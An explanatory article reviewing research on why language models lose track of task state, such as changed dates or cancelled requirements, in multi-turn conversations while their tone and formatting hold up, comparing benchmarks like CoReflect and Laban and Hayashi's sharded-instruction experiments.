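# Why language models lose track of tasks in long conversations while their style holds

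## What does a model have to keep track of in a conversation?

Large language models are programs that generate text by continuing the text they receive. They power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people use for tasks that take many messages, like planning a trip or getting a program to work. Models often do these tasks worse than they would if the user put the whole request into one message. The failure is easy to miss because the replies stay fluent and keep the tone and layout the user asked for, even when the model gets a date or decision from earlier in the conversation wrong. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that task scores fall faster than scores for adapting to the user as conversations get longer.

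### Turns, tokens and the context window

A *turn* is one user message together with the model's reply to it. The *history* is all the earlier messages in the conversation. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of about 1.33 tokens per English word. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. Anthropic's newest Claude models have a context window of a million tokens, which is enough to fit all of *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens.

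A chat model usually keeps no separate record of a task's progress. OpenAI tells developers that each request is "independent and stateless", so the developer's software continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with the new one. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier tokens still count as input at every turn. At the fifth turn, then, the model receives a transcript of four turns plus a new message, and it has to work out from that transcript where the task stands.

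A context window holds everything typed in a conversation, in order, with no mark on the parts that a later message cancelled. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", which is a bit generous, because someone planning a trip tends to keep the current plan in mind rather than every earlier version.

Some information does drop out of the history. Many models write out reasoning before they reply. Anthropic's software strips that reasoning from later requests on older Claude models, but keeps it by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. A conclusion that a model reached in its reasoning at turn 2 but left out of its reply is therefore still available at turn 5 on some models but not on others. In very long conversations, chat applications may also discard the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (*compaction*). But length limits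 can't fully explain the problem, because Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, saw performance drop with as few as two turns, far too few to reach those limits.

### Task state and style

*Task state* is the information needed at a given point to continue a task correctly: the requirements so far, the decisions made, the results obtained and the steps left. *Style adherence* means keeping to a tone, format or level of detail across turns.

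Li and colleagues had a language model grade conversations from 1 to 5 on style and on task progress, which roughly match keeping to a style and keeping track of a task. To score 5 on style, the assistant had to keep its adapted style throughout and respect every prohibition, such as never using bullet points. A 5 on task progress required it to move the task forward by itself and combine the pieces into output the user could act on. They group the style grade with grades for layout and for anticipating what the user needs next, under *personalisation*.

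Some conversations carry little task state. Laban and Hayashi call a conversation *episodic* when its turns relate to each other but a grader can still judge each one alone. In their own tests, a model has to combine information from several turns. One test splits a school arithmetic problem into five messages. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. He makes 20 an hour and 8 melt, which leaves 12, so the answer is five hours. A model that responds with a solution after the fourth message will answer three hours, and has to revise that when the fifth arrives.

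### A booking in five turns

In a fictional case with more to keep track of, a user wants to book a trip and asks at the start for short, friendly replies with the details in bullet points.

| Turn | What happens | Correct task state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants trains for two from London to Edinburgh on 12 March, returning two days later, and a hotel near the station, for at most £400 in all. The model lists some trains. | Two travellers. Out 12 March, back 14 March. Hotel near the station for two nights. Limit £400. Left to do: choose trains, find a hotel, pay. |
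| 2 | The user picks the 10:00 out and the 15:00 back. The model gives the fare, £180 for both people. | Two travellers. Out 12 March at 10:00, back 14 March at 15:00, £180. Hotel near the station for two nights, at most £220. Left to do: find a hotel, pay. |
| 3 | The user asks to go a week later on the same trains. The model replies that both run and that the fare is now £210. | Two travellers. Out 19 March at 10:00, back 21 March at 15:00, £210. Hotel near the station for two nights from 19 March, at most £190. Left to do: find a hotel, pay. |
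| 4 | The user drops the hotel, having found a friend to stay with, and asks for seats at a table. The model finds some at no extra cost. | Two travellers. Out 19 March at 10:00, back 21 March at 15:00, table seats, £210 against a limit of £400. No hotel. Left to do: pay. |
| 5 | The user asks for a summary to check before paying. The model writes one. | Unchanged, except that the user must now approve the summary before payment. |

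Now suppose the model's last reply is this:

> We're nearly there! Here's your Edinburgh trip:
> - Two travellers, table seats both ways
> - Out: 12 March, 10:00
> - Back: 14 March, 15:00
> - Total: £210, no hotel
>
> Shall I book it?

The reply is short, friendly and bulleted, as the user asked. Most of the content is also correct, including the new fare and the absence of a hotel. But the dates are a week off, so a user who only glances at the list could pay for the wrong trains.

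To get the style right, the model only needed to follow the pattern of any one of its four earlier replies, but a correct summary needs information from all four earlier turns. The number of travellers comes from turn 1, the train times from turn 2 and the table seats from turn 4. The history contains two fares, and only the later one counts. The summary has to leave out the hotel because of a message that came three turns after the request for it. The only outward date in the transcript is 12 March, which is now wrong. The user said "a week later", so the model has to add seven days to get 19 March, and move the return journey as well.

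This suggests a difference between style and task state. A model can often copy style from any recent reply, but it has to assemble task state from several messages, some of which cancel others. A made-up example can't show that this difference explains why models lose track of tasks while their style holds.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, either. If the model had written out the new dates in its third and fourth replies, it could have copied them as easily as the tone. Users also revise style, for instance by asking for bullets and later for plain paragraphs. Li and colleagues describe the opposite failure from the booking. The user asked for results in a table and the model complied, but in a later turn it went back to running text while the content stayed correct. If what matters is whether the model can copy something or has to assemble it, tests should show that style suffers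 when the user changes it midway and that task state holds up better when every reply restates it.

Published test sets contain cases much like the booking. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a benchmark on judging how models use personal information, includes an example in which a user is choosing a school. The user first insists on a fully online programme, later agrees in passing that hybrid programmes are fine because work has become predictable, then deals with something unrelated before returning to the choice. The faulty reply sounds attentive but still filters every option by the online-only requirement. Unlike in the booking example, the user stated the old requirement much more emphatically than its replacement. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn travel planning, stores the active constraints and the requested update alongside each request, much like the right-hand column of the table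 above.

### When systems kept the state in slots

Older dialogue systems maintained that column during the conversation, which is called *dialogue state tracking*. *Do you follow me?* (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022) describes the dialogue state as a set of predefined slots, each with a value, such as "book day = Friday". The tracker updates the slots at each turn, and the system uses them to choose its next action. The early trackers described in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) were little more than a form, with a procedure for resolving conflicts when the user's intention changed. In the booking, the slot for the outward date would hold 12 March for two turns and 19 March from then on.

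In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected about 10,000 such dialogues by having one person play a tourist and another a clerk. The clerk entered the tourist's wishes into a web form that queried the database and kept its contents from turn to turn, so filling in the form also produced a record of the state. Some of the tourists' goals had no match in the database, so those tourists had to change their plans partway through.

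Someone had to define the slots in advance, which works for hotels and trains but much less well for "help me fix this program". The trackers also made many mistakes. The best one that Jacqmin and colleagues list got every slot right on only 61% of turns in a later version of MultiWOZ, a dataset with known labelling errors. A wrong value could also carry over into all the turns that followed.

General chat models have no such form by default and work directly from the conversation history. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied how eight open models do this, training simple classifiers to read values from the models' internal activations. After a user had changed a value, the classifiers could still recover the old value at the point where the user first mentioned it, and the new value at its own first mention. They were right roughly nine times in ten in each case, compared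 with five times in ten for guessing. This is unsurprising, because in these models later text cannot alter the internal representation of earlier text.

The more telling test used conversations in which a model had used a value after it had been replaced. Hiding the old mention corrected 17 of 28 errors in one model and 47 of 121 in another, while hiding unrelated passages corrected about a tenth or fewer. The old mention was therefore causing a good share of the mistakes.

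Dokme and Heck describe the pattern as "append, select, deploy". Information accumulates, and the model has to select what currently applies and then use it in its output. The models tested were small and mid-sized, and the larger ones did much better. On pairs of dialogues that differed only in which value was current, the rate of getting both right ranged from 3% for a small model to 72% for one of the largest. Frontier models probably select even better, but they still have to do the same task.

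*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis, that the model has the correction but the correction does not fully cancel the "stale task state". In programming, old state can also survive outside the messages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who corrects an assumption after three turns, when the plan, the choice of files and the half-finished code are already based on it. The current task then "no longer exists in one authoritative place".

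### Three things people call length

The booking is five turns and a few hundred tokens long, less than a thousandth of a million-token window. It also contains a short chain of *dependent steps*, meaning steps that need the result of an earlier one. The new outward date determines the return date, the two dates determine the fare, and the fare determines what remains for a hotel. People use "length" to mean the number of turns, tokens or dependent steps, but a conversation can easily be long by one of these measures and short by another.

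A conversation of forty unrelated trivia questions has many turns, but they hardly depend on each other. Pasting in *The Great Gatsby*, at about 64,000 tokens, and asking for the narrator's name makes a long input with one turn and hardly any steps. A single turn can also contain many steps. In a deliberately simple test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps in one turn and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, though both models are now old.

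Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, distinguish work whose state can be written down and found again from work whose state depends on everything so far. Every item in the booking is the first kind. Their example of the second is counting a long row of identical symbols, where each symbol adds to the total but the total can't be read from any single symbol.

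There is decent evidence that steps and tokens matter separately. Belcak and colleagues gave models real software problems and started a fresh context after every action, carrying over only the task and a written summary of the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% of the problems this way, compared with 84.4% with the full history, while its largest context shrank from 173,000 tokens to 15,000. Cutting the tokens lowered the success rate only slightly, though the tasks still took many dependent steps.

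*ProgramDistill* (2026) tests models on software tasks that require increasingly long series of repairs, each building on earlier ones. The average score across nine models fell from 83.4% on the shallowest tasks to 23.1% on the deepest, at eight levels. The median prompt length roughly doubled, but most of that growth came by the fourth level, and scores kept falling afterwards. Scores also fell with depth among runs with similar prompt sizes. Longer prompts alone therefore don't explain the drop, though deeper tasks may be harder in ways other than the number of steps.

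In everyday use, the three lengths mostly rise together because a bigger task takes more messages, more text and more steps. The same is true of the conversations that Li and colleagues graded, where a planning program set the number of turns based on what each task required.

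## Does task completion really fall faster than style?

Task completion probably does fall faster than style in the conversations that Li and colleagues tested, but the direct evidence is one chart and a few sentences in a paper about a better way to grade conversations automatically. Conversation length was one of several things they checked. Other studies find similar patterns, but none measures quite the same thing.

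### How the test worked

Li and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, started with 30 fictional users (*personas*) and 40 scenarios in which the user wants to learn something, look up facts, produce something such as a weekly report, or just talk for company or support. A model removed implausible pairs, such as a young student tutoring a senior engineer, leaving 953 of a possible 1,200.

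Each persona has traits, which describe how the user writes, and preferences, which describe the replies the user would like. A planning program set the number of turns each task needed, 6.85 on average, and wrote instructions for the user's side of every turn. In one plan, the user is an impatient senior developer who wants an explanation of photosynthesis. The user asks for a balanced chemical equation in the first turn and a summary in the fourth, which tests whether the model retains the equation. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user, and each of seven models played the assistant.

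Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge. It took notes on each reply, combined them into strengths and weaknesses, and then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on six rubrics, or sets of grading criteria. Three of these make up *Task Completeness*:

- staying within the right subject, for instance not mixing up fiction and fact
- delivering complete output that doesn't break off halfway
- moving the task forward until the user has something usable

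The other three are the grades for style, layout and anticipating the user's needs, which make up *User-Centric Personalization*.

The team ran this process three times. After each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of the judge's explanations, looked for patterns in what models did well and badly, and rewrote the rubrics to match. The planner used the same findings to write new conversations that tested the weaknesses more precisely.

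### What happened in longer conversations

As conversations got longer, scores for task completeness and personalisation fell in all seven models, and task completeness fell more. Large and small models scored about the same in short conversations, but their scores diverged in longer ones. Li and colleagues describe personalisation as "stable", which is slightly too strong because it also declined. Their text gives no numbers for either decline.

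The long conversations here are also fairly short. Under the scenario definitions, a conversation counts as long if it has at least seven turns, and the ones that human raters checked in the last round averaged about 5,800 tokens.

Because the judge scored whole conversations, the result compares long conversations with short ones. It doesn't show that a model was doing worse at turn 8 than at turn 2. Scores could fall with length even if a model were equally reliable at every turn. A single minor slip in style lowers a conversation's style score from 5 to 4, and a model that slips in one reply out of fifty will get through 92% of four-turn conversations without a slip, but only 85% of eight-turn ones. The same applies to mistakes in the task. So the fall in both scores is weak evidence that models deteriorate as a conversation goes on, and the difference between the two declines is more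 interesting.

### Which scores were low

The published figures show what the models were bad at, but they are averages over conversations of all lengths, so they can't show an effect of length. The table gives the scores for moving the task forward ("progress") and for keeping to a style ("style") in the first and last rounds.

| Model | Progress, round 1 | Style, round 1 | Progress, round 3 | Style, round 3 |
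|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.29 | 4.69 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.39 | 4.68 | 3.53 | 4.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.12 | 4.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.25 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-Next | 4.70 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.67 | 4.71 | 4.59 | 4.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.74 | 4.77 | 4.70 | 4.79 |

In round three, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.45 points lower on progress than on style, by far the largest gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap, and DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better on progress than on style.

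The weakness is limited to parts of Task Completeness. Haiku 4.5 got 4.64 for staying within the right subject, a little higher than its style score. Personalisation scores were also uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only 4.13 for anticipating the user's needs, compared with 4.68 for layout.

Sonnet 4.5's two weak spots, personalisation and task progress, both involve initiative. The progress score rewards moving the task forward unprompted, and a model that "needs nudging and has errors" gets a 3. Suppose one model writes the wrong dates in the Edinburgh booking, and another gets everything right but waits for the user to bring up each next step. Both would lose marks for progress, but only the first has lost track of the task. The published scores don't separate these cases. This is probably the most serious problem with treating the study as evidence about task state, and it would remain even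 if the effect of length were certain.

### Why the gap grew between rounds

Averaged over the seven models, style scored 0.18 points higher than progress in round one, 0.38 higher in round two and 0.55 higher in round three. The models were the same in every round, and the conversations didn't get longer (those that human raters read averaged about 5,900 tokens in round one). So the gap grew because the rubrics and the test conversations changed.

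Li and colleagues think the early rubrics were too vague to reveal existing differences, and they have some evidence for this. Three graduate students rated conversations from 40 of the persona-scenario pairs using the same rubrics as the judge, and the judge agreed with them more in each round. Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose from 0.44 to 0.59, which is still only moderate.

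But the planner was also targeting known weaknesses. If round one suggested that models kept their style well but made poor progress, the next round would test progress harder and the gap would widen. The rubrics and conversations changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The direction of the gap seems fairly reliable, since every model already scored higher on style than on progress in round one, but its size depends heavily on the test.

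Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no gap, but this is hard to interpret for a related reason. It rewrote the rubrics on which it then came first, and a model from the same family did the judging. The result therefore may not show that a capable enough model can keep up both the task and the style. Any favouritism wasn't crude, because the progress scores Gemini 2.5 Flash gave itself fell from 4.54 to 4.12 over the three rounds, but a different judge would have made the result more convincing. All seven models are also from 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

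### Was it a fair comparison?

The test favored style because the model received the persona's traits at the beginning, while the task arrived one turn at a time. This advantage was limited, because the judge saw the user's preferences about replies but the model had to infer them from the traits and the messages. That probably wasn't very hard, since someone who writes tersely will often want terse replies.

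Style scores were also close to the maximum, between 4.54 and 4.79 in round three. If the judge was lenient about style, a real decline could look smaller than it was. Averaging over 953 conversations removes most random grading errors, but not a consistent bias like this one. There is also no particular reason to think a one-point drop in style is equivalent to a one-point drop in progress, so "faster" is less precise than it seems.

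Later work gives some reason to doubt how well judges can grade style. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to do tasks in an assigned role, such as data scientist, and graded the same conversations for consistency in the task and in style. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher for style. GPT-5.4 scored 89 out of 100 for style consistency and the equivalent of about 85 for task consistency. But human annotators and the judge agreed so little about style consistency that Ji and colleagues use those scores only as description. Nearly all the conversations also ran to the maximum of five turns, so they can't show an effect of length. Li and colleagues, however, found similar human agreement for style (0.58) and progress (0.56), which suggests that their style scores weren't just noise.

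Longer conversations probably contained harder tasks, since the planner matched length to the task. They also contained a different mix of tasks. Conversations for companionship or support had the longest plans, averaging 7.23 turns, and it's less clear what counts as completing the task in those than in writing a report.

An older study suggests that difficulty could produce the whole pattern by itself. Zhao, Vania and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLens*, tested models from 2024 on simple tasks such as booking a restaurant, and on tasks that combined several areas, such as a flight, a hotel and a rental car. These were the results for Claude 3 Sonnet:

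| | Simple tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 96% | 77% |
| Personalisation (out of 4) | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Naturalness (out of 5) | 3.86 | 3.84 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.71 | 4.79 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.74 | 5.64 |

Completion fell by almost a fifth while the other scores barely moved, and the conversations were less than one turn longer. The scoring explains some of the drop, because completion was all or nothing and a task with more parts has more ways to fail. But if Li and colleagues were seeing the same thing, their description would be right and length would be the wrong explanation. Users wouldn't notice the difference, but it would matter to someone trying to fix the problem, because shortening the history doesn't make a task easier.

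### Diagnoses that get worse while the conversation improves

*Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman et al., 2025) found a similar split in simulated conversations about mental health. OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1 asked a patient questions, gave a diagnosis and discussed what to do next. GPT-4o played the patients, who came from 181 medical exam cases, and revealed facts only when the other model's messages touched on them. The diagnosis is a decent test of task state because the model has to combine facts that came up at different points.

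DeepSeek-R1's rate of exactly correct diagnoses was 29.6% lower in conversations where it sent 10 to 15 messages than in those where it sent 5. This is presumably a relative drop, since R1 was exactly right in only 31% of conversations overall. A 29.6% drop from that level would be about nine percentage points. Meanwhile, the scores for conversation flow and readability improved.

The improvements in flow and readability are weak evidence about style, even though the overall result looks like a model losing the task while keeping its manner. The flow score depends partly on covering every stage of a consultation in reasonable depth, which is easier in a longer conversation. The readability score comes from a standard formula for how hard a text is to read, and a text can be readable without keeping to the style a user asked for.

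Chandra and colleagues graded how well the models conveyed the patient's risk of a health problem and how serious it could be, the study's closest measures of personalisation. R1's scores on these fell by 12.8% and 6.7% in the longer conversations. In the worst conversations, the researchers found replies that were warm and supportive but not specific to the patient. In one, R1 told a patient that the symptoms might point to bipolar disorder or schizophrenia without explaining how likely that was. This fits with Sonnet 4.5's low score for anticipating needs. In both studies, the style of the replies held up better than the parts of personalisation that require thinking about the user's situation.

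Length has the same problem here as before, possibly to a greater degree. R1 itself decided when to stop asking questions and give a diagnosis, within a limit of five turns for each stage, so a confusing case would lead to both more questions and more wrong answers. The paper's text and its table disagree about which model had longer conversations, but the figures for each stage add up to about 14 messages for R1, counting both sides. About seven of those came from the model, so a conversation with ten or more would be well above average. The drop in accuracy may therefore be due more to difficult patients than to long histories.

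### Evidence that style doesn't hold

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) provides the clearest evidence against the claim that task completion falls faster than style. Ratings of human-written replies improved slightly as the dialogue went on, while ratings of the model's replies got worse. The model's ratings for naturalness and keeping the context fell at almost the same rate, with estimated effects of -0.021 and -0.020 per turn.

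Naturalness isn't the same as style adherence, and role-play gives a model less of a task to lose track of than a booking does. Even so, the result goes against the idea that style generally holds in long conversations. Assigned personas can also fade over time.

How personalisation changes during a conversation also varies by task. When Zhao and colleagues scored it at each turn, it rose in conversations about films and music, where the model could learn what the user liked. It fell in later turns when the task was sending messages, perhaps because attention shifted from the user's preferences to getting the message sent. An average over many kinds of task could look flat because these rises and falls cancel out.

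### What newer models do

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations in which a simulated user makes a vague request and then follows up twice. A user might ask when the big game is, and the model has to find out which sport and team before it looks up the answer. All nine models succeeded less often on each follow-up than on the first request. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, succeeded on 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of first follow-ups and 68.6% of second follow-ups. It completed all three requests in 39.8% of conversations.

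So task success still drops after the first request in a much stronger model than the ones Li and colleagues used, but it doesn't keep dropping. Every model lost more at the first follow-up than at the second, and Opus 4.8 partly recovered, which doesn't look like a steady effect of length. Some of the drop may also come from the grading. The judge had only the search results for the current request, so it could mark a model down for correctly reusing earlier results. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much difference this makes.

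They also graded each conversation for quality, including how consistent, relevant and efficient the model was. Each grade covers a whole conversation, so the grades can't show whether quality held while success fell. But a model can score well on quality and still fail its tasks. The models' rankings on quality and on task success had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same order, even though factual correctness made up 30% of the quality score. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first for quality and second to last for success. On one problem it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests.

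## How much is lost when one task is spread over several turns?

The long conversations in *CoReflect* probably contained harder tasks than the short ones. Laban and Hayashi avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the user explained it all at once or over several turns. Their paper won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). Several teams have since run the same tasks on newer models.

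### Cutting up an instruction

Laban and Hayashi took about 100 instructions for each of six tasks from existing tests and cut them into pieces called *shards*, like the five messages of the snowball problem. The first shard gives the overall goal, and each later one adds a detail. They used GPT-4o to propose the cuts, then checked and edited them so that the shards together contained the same information as the original instruction.

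In a *sharded conversation*, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has all the shards, and at each turn it picks one that fits the conversation, rewords it slightly and sends it. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulated user can reply with the shard that gives the number. The software grades every answer the model gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming, but telling it raised scores by only about 1%.

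Each model did each task in three conditions:

- **FULL**: the original instruction in one message
- **CONCAT**: the shards in one message, as a bulleted list
- **SHARDED**: the shards over several turns

CONCAT tests whether cutting up and rewording the instruction damaged it. If a model does well in FULL and CONCAT but badly in SHARDED, the wording isn't the problem.

Four of the tasks are pass or fail: writing a Python function (Code), writing a database query (Database), writing commands for a software tool (Actions) and solving school arithmetic problems (Math). The other two, writing a caption for a table (Data-to-text) and summarising about twenty documents (Summary), are scored from 0 to 100. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each test ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

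The grading favours SHARDED because a model gets credit for the best answer it gives at any point in the conversation. It may have five attempts at the snowball problem in SHARDED, compared with one in FULL.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Laban and Hayashi therefore calculated three measures from the scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ that a model got over $N$ runs of one instruction:

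$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar{P}$ is the *average performance*. $A$ is the *aptitude*, roughly how well the model does on good runs. $U$ is the *unreliability*, the gap between good runs and bad ones. Each measure was then averaged over all the instructions.

Here is a made-up example in which a model summarises the same documents ten times:

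| | Scores, lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 15 |
| Several turns, erratic model | 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Several turns, weaker model | 52, 52, 57, 57, 62, 62, 62, 62, 67, 67 | 60 | 67 | 15 |

The average falls from 88 to 60 in both cases. But starting again gives a user who got a bad summary a decent chance of a better one if the model is erratic, because it can still write good summaries, while it would hardly help with the weaker model.

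### What the 15 models lost

Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on nearly every task. Laban and Hayashi report a fall from 90% to 65%, or 25 percentage points, in their introduction and an average drop of 39% in their abstract. The 39% is a relative drop. They calculated the share of its FULL score that each model kept on each task, and these shares averaged 61%.

That difference in units doesn't fully explain why the two figures disagree, because a fall from 90 to 65 is a relative drop of only 28%. The 90 and 65 also don't match the published results table, where the 15 models average about 84% in FULL and 49% in SHARDED on the four pass-or-fail tasks. The 39% figure is consistent with the table, so it's the better one to quote.

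In CONCAT, models kept 95.1% of their FULL performance on average, so rewording can't explain most of the loss. Three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92%, so rewording does some harm to weak models.

Laban and Hayashi report that aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The strongest models lost most of their advantage in consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude fell from 83 to 71, and its unreliability rose from 13 to 50. Llama 3.1 8B's unreliability was already 49 when the model got everything in one message, and rose to 56.

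Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able, more like the erratic model in the example than the weaker one. That seems broadly right, but the measures exaggerate the contrast on pass-or-fail tasks, where each run scores either 0 or 100. If a model goes from solving a problem ten times out of ten to three times out of ten, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Almost any moderate fall in the success rate will therefore look like a loss of reliability. The results do show that the models could still solve most of the problems in some runs.

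Lowering a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, doesn't fix this in sharded conversations. With a single message, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8, but in sharded conversations unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was zero too. Models aren't perfectly deterministic at temperature zero, and Laban and Hayashi think that a tiny difference in an early reply can change everything that comes after it.

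Reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The test included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both now old. They kept 64% and 61% of their FULL performance, about the same as the other models.

### Two turns are enough

To see how much the number of turns matters, Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged shards to make versions with two to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with everything in one message, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 with one message to 45 with two shards and 65 with three, then stayed between 53 and 59 with four or more.

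Length alone probably doesn't explain the loss, since GPT-4o's performance fell more between one message and two than between two and eight. The conversations were also short, with most fitting within 8,000 tokens and even the summaries needing fewer than 20,000. GPT-4o still got another 22 points worse after the second piece, so Laban and Hayashi slightly overstate the case when they say that the number of pieces hardly matters. They also point out that these instructions were unusually complex, so even half of one leaves the model a lot to guess.

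Splitting a task over several turns is probably harmless if each turn only adds to the work already done. In a seventh task, the simulated user sent a ten-sentence German document two sentences at a time, and at each turn the model had to translate everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did as well as when they got the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the snowball problem. This evidence is limited, because the score measured overlap with a reference translation and could miss problems that span several sentences.

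### What newer models lose

Laban's team has since rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026).

In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment on five models. These were the gaps between FULL and SHARDED, averaged over the six tasks on a scale from 0 to 1:

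| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

All the models lost a lot on Actions and Database. Losses on Code and Math depended more on the model. Summary scores were the most stable, possibly because they were already so low in FULL (22 out of 100 on average in the original study) that they had little room to fall.

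GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is nearly a third smaller than GPT-4o's, which may reflect progress, but GPT-4o's own gap also varied between experiments. It was 0.19 in the replication and 0.28 in the original, where its six-task average fell from 73 to 45. The replication graded only the last answer, which should have made the gap larger, if anything. One possible reason it was smaller is that Li, Li and colleagues capped replies at 1,000 tokens. Laban and Hayashi attribute part of the loss to long replies, which tend to contain more assumptions. A cap would prevent the longest replies, but it could also cut off good answers in either condition, so it's hard to know whether it narrowed or widened the gap.

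A test published in the same month found much bigger losses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 of the pass-or-fail problems. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the models got each problem in one message and 55.4% when they got it over several turns. Four of the models are recent: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. This is how their averages compare with those of Laban and Hayashi's 15 models:

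| Task | 15 older models, one message | 15 older models, several turns | 4 recent models, one message | 4 recent models, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72% | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| Database | 88% | 36% | 95% | 41% |
| Actions | 90% | 51% | 94% | 42% |
| Math | 87% | 60% | 96% | 68% |

The recent models have nearly solved Code, but they still lose more than half their accuracy on Database and Actions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the recent models because Chen and colleagues also graded only the last answer. Some of the 15 older models were very small.

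Chen and colleagues suggest that training for coding assistants, which work through long exchanges, may explain the progress on Code. Models may also have memorised some of the coding problems, which come partly from a well-known 2021 test, and so be able to fill in the missing details. The progress is fragile. When the simulated user asked two extra questions that changed nothing about the task, accuracy on Code fell from 99% to 68% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 88% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 5, but barely changed for GPT-5.6 Luna.

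GPT-5.6 Luna was in both September tests, losing about 14 points in the replication and about 30 in Chen and colleagues' test. Chen and colleagues left out captions and summaries, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if Luna had lost nothing on those two tasks in the replication, its average loss on the other four would have been only about 21 points. The size of the loss depends a lot on how researchers run the test, so comparing models within one study is much safer than comparing numbers across studies.

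Other kinds of test point the same way:

- *SCB* (2026) tested speech models. Four commercial systems, all from older model families, scored 5 to 25 points lower in SHARDED than in CONCAT. GPT-4o Realtime did better in SHARDED (76.6%) than in FULL (70.0%), but better still in CONCAT (81.6%), so comparing it only with FULL would have hidden the loss. A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in all three conditions.
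- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gave models access to a search over documents. This improved their answers, but every search method still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces.
- *TurnWise* (2026) compared chat models with their own single-turn answers, and even GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns.

### When a length limit fails before a booking does

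*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested nine models on three tasks closer to customer service. GPT-5 wrote about 100 conversations for each task, plus single-message versions for comparison. In the first task, the user asks at the start for answers of at most five sentences, chats about other things, and then asks for something that invites a long answer, such as the rise and fall of the Byzantine Empire. In the second, the model has to pick the right tool for each request as the user moves between topics like stocks and the weather. In the third, the user reserves a restaurant table but changes their mind, makes small talk or mentions other people's bookings, and the model has to give the final date, time and number of people.

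| Task | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to five sentences | 80% | 39% |
| Choosing the right tool | 100% | 77% |
| Extracting the reservation | 98% | 86% |

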